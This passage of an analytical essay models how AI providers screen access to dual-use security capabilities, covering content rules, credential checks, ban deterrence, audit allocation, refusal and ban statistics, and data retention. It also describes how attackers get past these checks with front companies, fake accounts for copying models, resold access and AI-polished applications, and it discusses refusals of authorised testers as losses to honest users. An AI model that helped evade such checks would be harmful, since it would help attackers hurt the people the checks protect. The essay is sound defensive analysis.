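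Under their framework, experts rate the task itself. They judged that this one would accomplish much of a theft, carried a medium risk of harm, and would rarely be needed by legitimate users. The strictest sample policy allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least a moderate defensive benefit, so it would refuse this request however it was introduced.

Judging the content of requests can be much more precise than banning topics. Administrators often ask how to make a program start automatically on a Windows computer. The same question about a particular brand of network device is rarer, needs more expertise and is riskier, because intrusions on such devices are harder to detect. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both questions in the same category, but Linder and colleagues' experts rated them differently. Irregular adds that timing matters, because an exploit for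 a flaw published this morning is more dangerous than one for a flaw that most organisations repaired years ago.

A policy based on content has two main weaknesses. It must treat a tester and a thief the same way when they send the same request, and if it evaluates each request separately, it can miss a harmful project made up of ordinary steps. Linder and colleagues acknowledge the second weakness and recommend additional controls that evaluate requests together.

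Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 shows the consequences of the first weakness. Anthropic sorted security requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It put penetration testing and exploit development in the high-risk category, and said that legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Because the filter could not determine either, Anthropic blocked these requests for everyone until it had better ways to limit them to people it knew to be honest.

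*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes categories of sensitive knowledge and matching credentials, which would supply that missing information. If a classifier places an answer in a restricted category with high confidence and the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. If the classification is uncertain, the system might let the model write the answer but log it more closely and review it before the user sees it.

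The argument for this is strongest for requests that a provider already refuses, because an honest user who is offered verification can decline it and be no worse off. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* concludes that safety need not suffer either, as long as verification deters nearly all attackers, which is again Spence's condition.

Verification imposes a new burden on honest users who make borderline requests that models currently answer. The paper estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But that is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens, and a virologist might be affected by the rule every day. A better argument for verification is that a virologist would usually need to verify only once.

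Credentials stay valid even when someone misuses them. A dishonest employee has the same certificate as an honest colleague, and so does a thief who has taken over the colleague's account. A content rule still protects against both because it can withhold the most dangerous answers from everyone.

Combining the two approaches is easier than choosing between them because they inform different parts of the admission rule, q < v/(v + h). The content of a request largely determines v and h, while credentials and past behaviour help to determine q. Suppose an anonymous user has a 0.1% chance of being malicious and a verified tester has a 0.01% chance, and that malicious users ask for exploits five times as often as honest ones. Both ask for an exploit for a flaw published that morning. The exploit is worth $100 to an honest user and would let a malicious one do $50,000 of harm, so the threshold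 for q is about 0.2%. Asking for the exploit raises the anonymous user's chance of being malicious to 0.5% and the verified tester's to 0.05%, so only the tester should get it.

Credentials make no difference when a request is very dangerous or almost harmless. If both users ask for ransomware that is worth $10 to an honest user and could do $1 million of harm, the threshold is 0.001% and the provider should refuse both. It should help both users fix a syntax error.

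The content of a request is also some evidence about q. Linder and colleagues treat a request's rarity among legitimate users as a weak sign of malice. They suggest that a future version might compare how often attackers and defenders make each request, which would estimate the likelihood ratio. They also suggest varying content policies by users' level of verification, so their suggestions for future work largely agree with those of the access-control proposal.

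### When the threat of a ban deters misuse

Monitoring can also discourage misuse before it happens. Let g be what a malicious user gains from an attack, p the chance that the provider catches it, L the loss from a ban, and F any other penalty, such as a fine or a prison sentence expressed in money. Misuse does not pay when

p(L + F) > g.

This assumes that attackers keep the gain even if the provider catches them, like a thief who has already sold the stolen records. If the provider always closes a caught attacker's account before the attacker can profit, attackers gain only when they aren't caught, so p(L + F) need only exceed (1 − p)g.

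A ban can't cost an attacker more than coming back under another identity would. Suppose an attack would earn $10,000, the provider catches one in five attacks, and there is no other penalty. To deter the attack, a ban must cost the attacker more than $50,000. If a new account needs only an email address and a $20 subscription, a ban costs $20, and the attack would be profitable even if the provider caught every attempt. If coming back requires someone else's passport and costs $2,000, the attack is still profitable. The gang in the previous section had to spend $60,000 to pass as a testing firm. If it had to spend that again after each ban, its expected loss per attack would be $12,000, which is more than the attack would earn.

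A lenient entry policy therefore weakens the threat of a ban. The provider can still stop an attack in progress by closing the account, but it will have to keep closing accounts if the attacker can easily return.

An identity check costs little for the deterrence it can add. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* puts the cost at under $2 per user, paid once, and describes the check's main purpose as keeping a trail for investigators and deterring misuse. An attacker with a genuine passport pays no more than an honest user the first time. After a ban, the attacker needs somebody else's document, provided the company has kept enough information to recognise the first one. A verified name also raises F, since the police know whom to look for.

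An honest user banned by mistake may lose more than a banned attacker, who can buy another identity and carry on. The honest user probably won't do that, and so loses the full value of access.

Anthropic also imposes a small penalty short of a ban by charging for some blocked requests. It normally doesn't charge for a request that its classifiers block before the model produces any output. On Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and the Opus 5 models, however, it charges for such requests if they concern biology, copying the model's abilities into another model, or developing frontier language models. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, which involve many attempts. Honest users whose requests are blocked by mistake also pay, which is presumably why Anthropic limits the charge to the categories with the fewest mistaken blocks.

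### Which accounts to audit

A provider can't have people review every account, so it has to decide which ones to check. Economists have studied this problem as costly verification, in which one side can learn the truth about the other only by spending resources on a check.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a contract between two parties, only one of whom can see how much a venture has earned. The other must pay for an audit to find out. If the audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract sets a constant payment and triggers an audit only when the informed party reports low earnings and asks to pay less. The informed party gains nothing by falsely reporting high earnings, so those reports need no audit. Ordinary debt works in much the same way, because a lender examines the borrower's accounts closely only when the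 borrower can't pay.

A provider has little reason to check a user who says they are a beginner and asks for nothing sensitive. It should check users whose claims could get them help it might otherwise refuse, such as those who say a company has authorised them to attack its server.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies how an owner should allocate a single item without charging for it. Several people want the item, and each privately knows how much the owner would gain by giving it to them. The owner can check a claim at a cost. The best rule names a favoured person and a threshold. If nobody else's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, reaches the threshold, the favoured person gets the item without a check. Otherwise, the owner checks only the person with the highest claimed value net of that cost and gives them the item if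 the claim is true.

This suits a programme with a fixed number of places better than AI access in general, because one person's use of a model rarely prevents another's. But a provider could use the same kind of default by serving well-known organisations without a detailed review and checking unfamiliar applicants only when they ask for something valuable.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider many claimants at once and let the auditor penalise those it catches. One of their examples is a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can afford to verify only some applications. A false claim of type k is worth

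pay(k) − p_k × pen(k),

where pay(k) is what the claim brings, p_k is the chance of an audit and pen(k) is the penalty. People lie when this exceeds what they would get by telling the truth. Where several outcomes are possible, the model assumes the one that is worst for the auditor.

Suppose ordinary access is worth $100 to a malicious user, a defensive tier $1,000 and an offensive tier $5,000, and that a user caught lying loses $10,000. To deter someone entitled only to ordinary access from lying, the provider must audit just over 9% of the defensive tier, since 1,000 − 0.09 × 10,000 = 100, and just over 49% of the offensive tier. With 1,000 defensive members and 100 offensive ones, that takes about 139 audits. Spreading those audits evenly would cover about 13% of each tier. That is more than the defensive tier needs, but a false claim to the offensive tier would still be worth about $3,700.

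The provider should set audit rates that leave each kind of false claim equally unattractive, which means checking the most valuable claims most often. Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty reduces the number of audits needed. If the loss in this example doubled to $20,000, about 70 audits would be enough. If the budget is too small to stop everyone from claiming the highest type, the provider should spend all of it on auditing that claim.

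They find that an auditor gains nothing by waiting to see the mix of claims before setting audit rates, as long as the penalty rises no faster, proportionally, than the payoff. A provider that meets this condition could announce its audit rates in advance, which would also help deter people who might otherwise underestimate them.

Two of the model's assumptions don't hold for AI providers. First, everyone in the model lies whenever lying benefits them, whereas most AI customers are honest, so a small audit budget would probably be less disastrous than in the model. Second, auditing a liar in the model always exposes the lie. If reviewers of the offensive tier recognised only half the false claims they audited, the provider would have to audit 98% of the tier's members instead of 49%.

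Das and colleagues also set audit rates by claim alone, while a provider can use its classifiers to pick out suspicious accounts. Reviewing flagged accounts first will usually find more misuse per hour, though most flags will still be false when malice is rare. But an attacker whom the classifier misses has no chance of being caught unless the provider also audits a few accounts at random. Random audits would also give the provider an estimate of the malicious share that doesn't depend on what its classifiers flag, which no provider appears to have. If one account in 1,000 were malicious, 10,000 random audits would find about 10, provided the reviewers could recognise misuse.

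### What published error rates and ban counts measure

AI companies publish no false rejection rate in the welfare formula's sense, although several of their figures look like one.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* cites a wrongful refusal rate of about 0.5% for Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system of filters. The rate is per query, not per user, so someone who sends 200 queries a month could expect about one wrongful refusal a month if the errors were spread evenly.

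According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards switch users to a less capable model in under 5% of all sessions. This figure includes both justified and mistaken switches. Since few users are malicious, nearly all the affected sessions probably belong to honest people. They lose only part of the value, because the weaker model still answers them.

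Later figures are changes from an unstated starting level. Anthropic's 85% cut in biology switches is relative to the earlier number of switches. Kelly, on the blog of the security vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the security safeguards on Fable 5.1 would interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session than the earlier ones on Fable 5. Some of that reduction may come from a rule change, because Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the new safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. OpenAI likewise describes GPT‑6 Astra as better than GPT‑5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals, without giving a rate.

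Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on something the classifier isn't meant to block. If Fable 5 refuses to write an exploit for an authorised tester, the classifier has worked as intended, so Anthropic doesn't count an error. In the welfare formula, the same refusal is a false rejection, because an honest user has lost something of value. A classifier with a false positive rate of zero by Anthropic's definition could therefore still refuse many honest professionals.

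Outsiders can test a classifier by sending it questions they know to be harmless. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* does this with academic multiple-choice questions and defines the false positive rate as the share the classifier blocks. This rate doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless everyday requests. It may also become outdated, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

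Ban figures have a similar problem. Anthropic counted 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025, a period before the two half-years compared earlier. For each period, it also publishes how many people appealed and how many bans it overturned.

| | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
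| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The 0.37% in the last row probably understates the share of bans that were mistaken, because more than 96% of banned accounts never appealed. If Anthropic had wrongly banned those accounts as often as the ones that did appeal, it would have made about 1.2 million mistakes in the first half of 2026 instead of 42,000. The true number is probably between the two, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

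Calculating a false rejection rate would also require dividing the number of mistaken bans by the number of honest users, not the total number of bans. If Claude had 200 million honest users, 42,000 mistaken bans would affect 0.02% of them and 1.2 million would affect 0.6%. The rise in successful appeals from 3.3% to 10.6% could mean that bans became less accurate, or equally that reviewers became more generous or more innocent people appealed.

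If each appeal took a reviewer 15 minutes, reviewing the 398,000 appeals filed in the first half of 2026 would take almost 100,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 100 people for six months.

### Keeping records without reading them

A provider can see a pattern across requests only if it keeps the earlier ones. Suppose a user makes six requests in a month, each three times as common among malicious users and each suspicious for a different reason. A monitor that deletes each request after checking it would estimate the chance of malice at about 0.3% each time, while one that keeps all six would estimate it at 42% after the sixth.

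Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company ended that option for its Mythos-class models on 9 June 2026, and now stores prompts and answers on every platform that offers these models. It deletes them after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. Consumer accounts didn't change, because Anthropic already kept their data. By default, no employee can read the stored business conversations. If an automated system flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a tamper-proof log records the access.

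The law can require longer storage. US agencies can ask a company to preserve data for 90 days, though Anthropic notes that such a request does not by itself require it to disclose anything. But an agency can request only data that exists, so a company that keeps conversations for safety also makes them available to later legal demands. Forrester warns customers that safety monitoring now comes with possible government visibility.

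Banks, hospitals and law firms often have duties of confidentiality that make this kind of storage difficult, and OpenAI saw a chance to sell to them. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or, in a planned option, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for misuse across related requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of any alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the underlying text to appeal. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

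This protects privacy well, but it makes false alarms harder to correct. OpenAI's staff can't read a flagged conversation to see whether it was an authorised test, so they must rely on the classifier or on what the customer volunteers. A law firm may be unable to volunteer anything because it owes its clients confidentiality.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer-controlled storage that Anthropic is preparing, works in a similar way. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers. Customers can hold the encryption keys themselves. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any flags to the customer's staff to investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider.

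The system was due to reach customers in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for internal work with no retention. Filters still check their requests as they arrive. A large bank is very unlikely to be malicious, which supports exempting it, but someone else could use its account with a stolen password. Anthropic's own case for retention included the theft of login details from business customers, which it says is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

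Sending flags to the customer works well against a stolen password or a dishonest employee, because the customer wants to stop both. It doesn't work if the customer is a front for an attacker, because the warning then goes to the attacker. A provider that leaves the review of flags to its customers therefore needs to check more carefully who they are before admitting them.

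## Attackers who pass as honest users

Attackers who work out what a screen checks can spend money to resemble the users it admits, for example by setting up a front company. The detection rate then depends on how many attackers find this worthwhile, whereas the earlier welfare calculation treated it as a fixed property of the screen.

### When imitation pays

Suppose the screen refuses an undisguised attacker with probability δ₀ and one who imitates an honest user with the lower probability δ₁. Access is worth W_M to the attacker and the disguise costs C_M. Applying without a disguise yields (1 − δ₀)W_M on average, and applying with one yields (1 − δ₁)W_M − C_M. The attacker therefore imitates when

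(δ₀ − δ₁)W_M > C_M.

The left side is the value of access times the reduction in detection. If the screen stops every undisguised attacker and no disguised one, disguise leaves an attacker worse off exactly when C_M exceeds W_M, as in the separation condition for access tiers.

The screen in the worked example refused 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of honest ones. It would refuse an attacker who perfectly imitated an honest applicant only 5% of the time, so the disguise would raise the attacker's chance of getting access by 85 percentage points. An attacker who values access at $20,000 would pay up to $17,000 for the disguise.

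If posing as an honest user isn't worthwhile for any attacker, none do it and the two types stay separate. If it is worthwhile for every attacker, they all do it, which economists call pooling. If it is worthwhile only for some, perhaps because they already own a suitable company, only those attackers do it. The table applies this to the 100 attackers in the worked example.

| Outcome | Attackers who imitate | Detection rate | Welfare if h = $200,000 | Welfare if h = $2 million |
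|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separation | 0 | 90% | $44.95m | $26.95m |
| Partial imitation | 50 | 47.5% | $36.45m | −$58.05m |
| Full pooling | 100 | 5% | $27.95m | −$143.05m |

If all 100 attackers imitate honest users (full pooling), the screen refuses both groups at the same rate, so it does worse than open access, which yields $29.95 million. When each attacker does $200,000 of harm, the screen remains better than open access until 89 of them imitate honest users. When each does $2 million, the provider should close the model once 16 do. A provider that measured its detection rate before attackers learned the rule would expect to detect 90% of them, however many imitate.

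### Why a stricter requirement can miss the richest attackers

Suppose 90 of the 100 attackers are small-time thieves, who each value access at $2,000 and would do $100,000 of harm. The other 10 are well-funded groups, which each value access at $500,000 and would do $1.1 million of harm. The provider sets a requirement that costs 100 times as much to fake as to meet honestly, and anyone who fakes it gets in.

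If meeting the requirement costs an honest user $30, faking it costs $3,000 and the thieves give up. That prevents $9 million of harm and costs the 99,900 honest users about $3 million. If the provider raises the honest cost to $100, faking costs $10,000, which still doesn't deter the groups. Honest users then pay about $10 million, $7 million more than before, with no additional attackers deterred. To deter the groups, the requirement would have to cost each honest user more than $5,000, ten times what access is worth to them.

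More generally, if faking a requirement costs k times as much as meeting it honestly, the requirement can separate attackers from honest users only if k exceeds W_M/W_H, where W_H is what access is worth to an honest user. For the groups, that ratio is 1,000, but k is only 100. Asking for more of the same evidence doesn't change k, because it raises both costs in proportion. The provider would need a different kind of evidence, or it could accept that the requirement stops only thieves and reduce the honest cost to just over $20, which would still make faking too expensive for them.

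### Rules that expect people to game them

*Score-based mechanisms* (2024) distinguishes information that people can misstate without effort or expense, such as their needs and preferences, from evidence that takes effort or expense to falsify, such as a transcript. A statement of good intentions is information of the first kind, so it falls outside the theory of manipulable evidence, which concerns the second.

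*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from education. The number of books in a household predicts how well its children do at school, but if a school selected pupils on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, a decision-maker publishes a rule, and applicants may then change their features at a cost. An applicant gets +1 if accepted and −1 if refused, so they make a change only if the cheapest one that wins acceptance costs less than 2. The decision-maker wants to judge applicants by their original features.

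For a broad class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to learn a rule that is almost as accurate as possible under this kind of gaming. The class includes the book example, where going from 50 books to 100 means paying for 50 more. They also tested this method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. Their rule outperformed a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of its cost was wrong.

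A classifier that ignores gaming can end up barely more accurate than chance. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced Hardt and colleagues' experimental setting with other cost functions. A standard classifier was right 81% of the time on unmanipulated data but about 54% of the time after people adapted, when random guessing would have scored 50%. A classifier trained to anticipate the changes was right about 80% of the time. But it was trained with the same cost function that determined how people adapted, and an AI provider would have to guess how hard it is for attackers to disguise themselves.

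Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that information can leak, and that outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. A secret rule also leaves honest applicants guessing what to submit.

The usual remedy is for the provider to demand more than it needs. Suppose every attacker's company is less than 12 months old, and access is worth $6,000 to an attacker. Suppose also that anyone whose company is too young can buy an older one or pay for an accreditation that the provider accepts instead, and that either option costs $1,000 for each missing month of trading history. Under a 12-month rule, attackers with companies more than six months old would pay to cover the gap. Under an 18-month rule, covering the gap would cost every attacker more than $6,000, so they would give up. But honest firms between 12 and 18 months old would also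 have to pay, an average of $3,000 each if their ages are evenly spread.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the least effort or money that deserving applicants must spend, on average, to be accepted. They assume that looking more deserving takes more effort or money, and that looking less deserving takes none. Any rule is then equivalent to a threshold on the probability that an applicant is deserving. Raising the threshold above the level that would be best without gaming can make the institution more accurate, up to a point, but it also raises the social burden, so every gain in accuracy over the original threshold leaves deserving applicants worse off.

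Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against the burden on honest applicants, which usually means choosing a threshold between the ordinary one and the most accurate one. The extra burden can be small if few honest applicants fall between the ordinary threshold and the new one. For example, requiring firms to be at least 18 months old hardly affects a profession in which most firms are ten years old.

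### Putting less weight on evidence that people can game

Applicants also differ in how well they can game a rule. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who each have a gaming ability and a natural action, which they would take if nobody were judging them. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. Additional observers raise the stakes, so they can make the behaviour less informative for the existing ones. If several AI companies accepted the same credential, for example, people would gain more by faking it, and each company could learn less from it.

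Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how a decision-maker should respond. The decision-maker observes x and chooses y = βx + β₀, trying to match the person's natural action, η. The weight on the evidence is β. People inflate the evidence in proportion to that weight and to their gaming ability, γ, so

x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how easy the evidence is to manipulate.

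Suppose m = 1, and η and γ are independent, each with variance 1. If the decision-maker sets β₀ to remove any average error, the mean squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. Taking the evidence at face value (β = 1) gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring it (β = 0). A decision-maker who kept updating the rule on new data would settle at a weight of about 0.68, where the error is 0.32. The best weight is lower, about 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

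Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely increases misjudgments of applicants but noticeably reduces gaming, which makes the evidence more reliable. Once people have adapted to a weight of 0.59, however, the new data support a weight of about 0.74. The decision-maker has to keep the weight at 0.59 even though the evidence now looks better than that weight assumes. A firm that did this in a competitive market would be at a disadvantage, so Frankel and Kartik expect competition to lead to the worse, higher weight.

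This advice depends on people differing in how well they can game the evidence. If the only difference were that honest testers could produce good evidence more easily than thieves, as in Spence's model, the provider could still use it to tell them apart and would gain nothing by discounting it. AI access has elements of both cases, because a genuine tester can easily get a real certificate, while some attackers can fake one far more easily than others.

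Commitment can matter even more when the decision is yes or no. Suppose each of the 100 attackers does $2 million of harm, values access at $20,000 and can buy a perfect disguise for $8,000. Suppose also that screening is free and stops every undisguised attacker. If the provider admitted everyone who passed, all 100 attackers would buy the disguise, and the provider would do better to close. If it closed, no attacker would buy the disguise, and it would want to reopen. In equilibrium, about 25 attackers buy the disguise and the provider admits a random 40% of those who pass. Attackers who buy the disguise break even, because 40% of $20,000 is $8,000. The honest users' value equals the attackers' harm, so welfare is zero.

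If the provider could commit to admitting slightly fewer than 40% of applicants, no attacker would apply in disguise, and the admitted honest users would create almost $20 million. But with the attackers gone, each refusal would waste the $500 an honest user would have created, so the provider would be tempted to admit more people. The lottery would also fail if attackers could use one disguise for several applications.

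*Dynamic Test Design* (2026) studies repeated testing by someone who cannot commit to future tests, such as a manager who announces a probation policy but would rather end a costly probation early. A test that can reveal only bad candidates works best when staying on is worth little to them, because they then have little reason to cheat. When staying on is worth a lot, passing adds little, so a test that only good candidates can pass works better. A provider might therefore look for signs of misuse in cheap trial accounts but ask for proof of legitimate work from people who already have most of a tier's benefits.

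### Tests built to survive falsification

Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, in which each extra unit of evidence raises the decision by the same amount. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, looked for the best test of any kind when the person tested can secretly falsify the input. One of their examples is a car maker whose software lowers emissions only during the official test. The best test sets a pass mark above the standard the decision-maker cares about. If falsification is easy enough, the test also gives some unqualified applicants a chance of approval, so that they have nothing to gain by cheating.

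Suppose applicants have true safety scores from −10 to 10 and the provider wants to admit those at 0 or above. Approval is worth $10,000 to every applicant, and exaggerating costs $2,000 a point. A pass mark of 5 then admits exactly the applicants the provider wants. An applicant just below 0 would have to spend more than $10,000 to reach 5, while one at 3 exaggerates by two points and gets in. The provider wants the applicant at 3 to exaggerate, which Perez-Richet and Skreta call productive falsification.

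If exaggeration costs only $800 a point, an applicant just below 0 could reach the top mark of 10 for about $8,000. The best test then admits such applicants about 20% of the time if they don't exaggerate, because that chance is worth as much to them as paying $8,000 for certain approval. An applicant at −1 who doesn't exaggerate gets in 12% of the time. If exaggeration costs even less, the best test must also turn away some fully qualified applicants.

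This model fits AI access poorly in two ways. The test relies on honest people padding their applications, which a provider that bans false statements could hardly encourage. The model also assumes that the least suitable applicants find it hardest to reach the pass mark, but a state-backed group may be both the most dangerous applicant and the one that can disguise itself most easily.

A milder version of the idea, giving refused applicants a limited tier instead of nothing, is still useful. Attackers then gain less by faking their way into the higher tier, so fewer will find it worthwhile. This works as long as the limited tier is reasonably safe in an attacker's hands.

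Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a decision-maker who can observe how much an applicant has falsified and discount the result. This ability helps most when falsification is cheap, and if falsification is free, the test reveals nothing useful without it. So as AI makes documents cheaper to forge, providers have more reason to pay to check them at their source.

### When AI writes the application

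Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study employers whose applicants use AI to improve their application materials. An employer hires a fixed fraction of applicants. It can see each person's qualifications and work history, which the model combines into a single observable quality, Z. It can't see other useful qualities, X, or the person's manipulation ability, Θ. Applicants submit a report about X, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Someone with true quality x and manipulation ability θ who submits a higher report, r, pays

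c((r − x)/θ),

where c is a cost that rises ever more steeply. Honest reports are free. The employer announces its rule first, and applicants then choose what to report. Qian and Yu judge a rule by the value of the people it hires minus what applicants spend on manipulation.

Their main result is that reports lose value as manipulation ability becomes more dispersed among people with the same observable quality. In the limit, the best rule is to hire on observable quality alone, which they call strategic feature collapse. Unlike Frankel and Kartik, they prove this for every possible rule, including those that offer people a choice of hiring probabilities.

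The proof relies on comparing two applicants with the same work history. Suppose c(u) = u², and that one applicant's hidden quality is higher by 1 unit while the other's manipulation ability is higher by 2. No rule can make the higher-quality applicant more than 25 percentage points more likely to be hired, because the better manipulator would then gain by copying that applicant's report. If the gap in manipulation ability is 10, the limit is 1 percentage point.

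The employer loses information when some people become much better at manipulation than others. If everyone's ability rises by the same amount, the employer can raise the bar to match, so a general improvement in AI tools does not by itself cause the collapse.

Reports still have some value before the limit, and a two-track rule recovers nearly all of it when dispersion is large. The employer admits people with high observable quality without a report, and some of those below the cutoff can get in through a demanding report. The employer sets the bar high enough that even the best manipulator in that group would gain nothing by clearing it without a certain level of real quality. Anyone who passes this way must therefore be both a good manipulator and a good candidate. The rule misses good candidates who are poor manipulators, but it keeps out weak candidates.

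The amount recovered can be very small. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, hidden quality counts four times as much as observable quality and the employer hires half the applicants. Hiring on observable quality alone yields a value of 1.375 per applicant, and perfect information would yield about 1.76. The reports add roughly 5/(512s), where s is the scale of the dispersion, or about 0.001 at s = 10. If manipulation ability has no upper limit in any group, the gain disappears even faster as s grows, because the best manipulators can meet any standard.

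Qian and Yu also show that an employer who ignores the burden on applicants may keep demanding reports that no longer affect who gets hired. In an extreme case, preparing the reports uses up almost the entire benefit that successful applicants get from the job. An AI provider could make the same mistake by requiring a long form, since it doesn't lose the hours applicants spend on it.

Similarly, an AI provider can verify some facts about applicants but has to infer the rest from material they prepare, and it does not want to admit people simply because they are good at preparing it. Anthropic's Red Team tier also has something like two tracks, because a testing firm without an accreditation can submit other evidence instead.

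Other assumptions of the hiring model don't carry over to AI access. The most important is that manipulation ability is independent of hidden quality. That is plausible for surgeons with similar experience, whose skill at polishing a CV with AI need not reflect their skill in surgery. In AI access, the hidden quality is honesty, and some attackers are professional deceivers. Suppose 40% of malicious applicants and 20% of honest ones submit a flawless application. A flawless application then doubles the odds of malice, but if a provider used this fact, attackers would soon add a few deliberate mistakes. The correlation could also help the provider if most attackers were careless amateurs. Without knowing which kind of attacker is more common, a provider can't tell whether the hiring model overestimates or underestimates the usefulness of reports.

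The hiring model's fixed number of jobs is also the wrong assumption for most AI access. In the model, each person admitted by a report takes a place from someone else, but an AI provider can usually admit both, which makes a second track more attractive for AI than for hiring. However, one bad admission can do far more damage than a poor employee, which makes the track less attractive. Applicants in Qian and Yu's model also can't fake their observable quality, whereas an attacker can buy a company with a respectable history and be admitted through the direct track with no further questions.

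### Fake accounts, resold access and the attacks on Korean banks

Attackers imitate honest users on the largest scale when they copy a model. Anthropic says they often use thousands of fake accounts to do this. Copying requires a great many answers, and a single account that requested them all would stand out, so the copier has to pay for many accounts that look like ordinary customers. If 5,000 accounts give a rival developer abilities worth $10 million, copying stays profitable until a check costs more than $2,000 per account to fake.

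Resale lets attackers share the cost of passing as honest users. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributes attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers", who sell access to models without permission. It also says that these tools give a typical attacker no new capability and that the attacks exploit familiar weaknesses. The harm comes from faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks.

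The agency was describing model access in general, but the same economics would apply to the verified tiers. The extortion gang in the earlier example had to spend $60,000 to pass as a testing firm. If a reseller spent that once and filled all 75 places in Anthropic's Red Team tier, the disguise would cost $800 per customer. Petty thieves who could not afford their own front company might then buy access. But the reseller would take on more risk, because one reckless customer could get the whole organisation banned.

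The autumn's attacks on South Korean financial firms had serious results, but they are weak evidence about mimicry. The Korea Times reported in *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) that attackers breached several institutions between late September and early October. The security company CrowdStrike reported in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) that the attackers stole data. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) describes a possible suspect, a 26-year-old in Guangdong province who used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed AI agent tool, and Anthropic's Claude Code. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that CrowdStrike could not confirm that this person was the attacker.

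Claude Code doesn't require membership of a verified tier, so its use doesn't show that anyone passed as a security professional, or that a stricter tier would have helped. ARTEX is dual-use too, since its original purpose was authorised testing. Moon (2026) reports in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* that CrowdStrike also blamed the victims' weak security. If CrowdStrike is right, part of the harm would probably have been possible without Claude, which lowers the value of screening out this attacker.

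### Which evidence is still costly to fake

AI has made it easier to produce anything that consists mainly of good writing. The best evidence comes from hiring studies cited by Qian and Yu. Galdin and Silbert found that employers now value customised applications less, and Cui and colleagues found a weaker link between tailored cover letters and hiring outcomes. But Wiles and colleagues found that a simpler writing aid, which corrected text without generating it, increased hiring by making CVs clearer. Writing help can therefore make honest people easier to recognise as well as making weak candidates look better.

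Statements of purpose, company websites, and sample reports with the client's name removed are now among the easiest evidence to fake when applying for AI access. A provider shouldn't give this evidence much weight, and it can save honest applicants time by asking for less of it. A short statement of purpose is still useful because the provider can compare it with what the user later does.

Proof of skill, such as a CVE credit for reporting a software vulnerability, is losing value more slowly because the vulnerability must still be real, but it was never strong evidence of honesty.

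A long record is harder to fake because it takes years to build, even though AI can write ten years of invoices in an afternoon. But an attacker can buy a company that already has one. A provider should therefore check whether the current owners and staff were there for the history they present, and look more closely if ownership changed recently.

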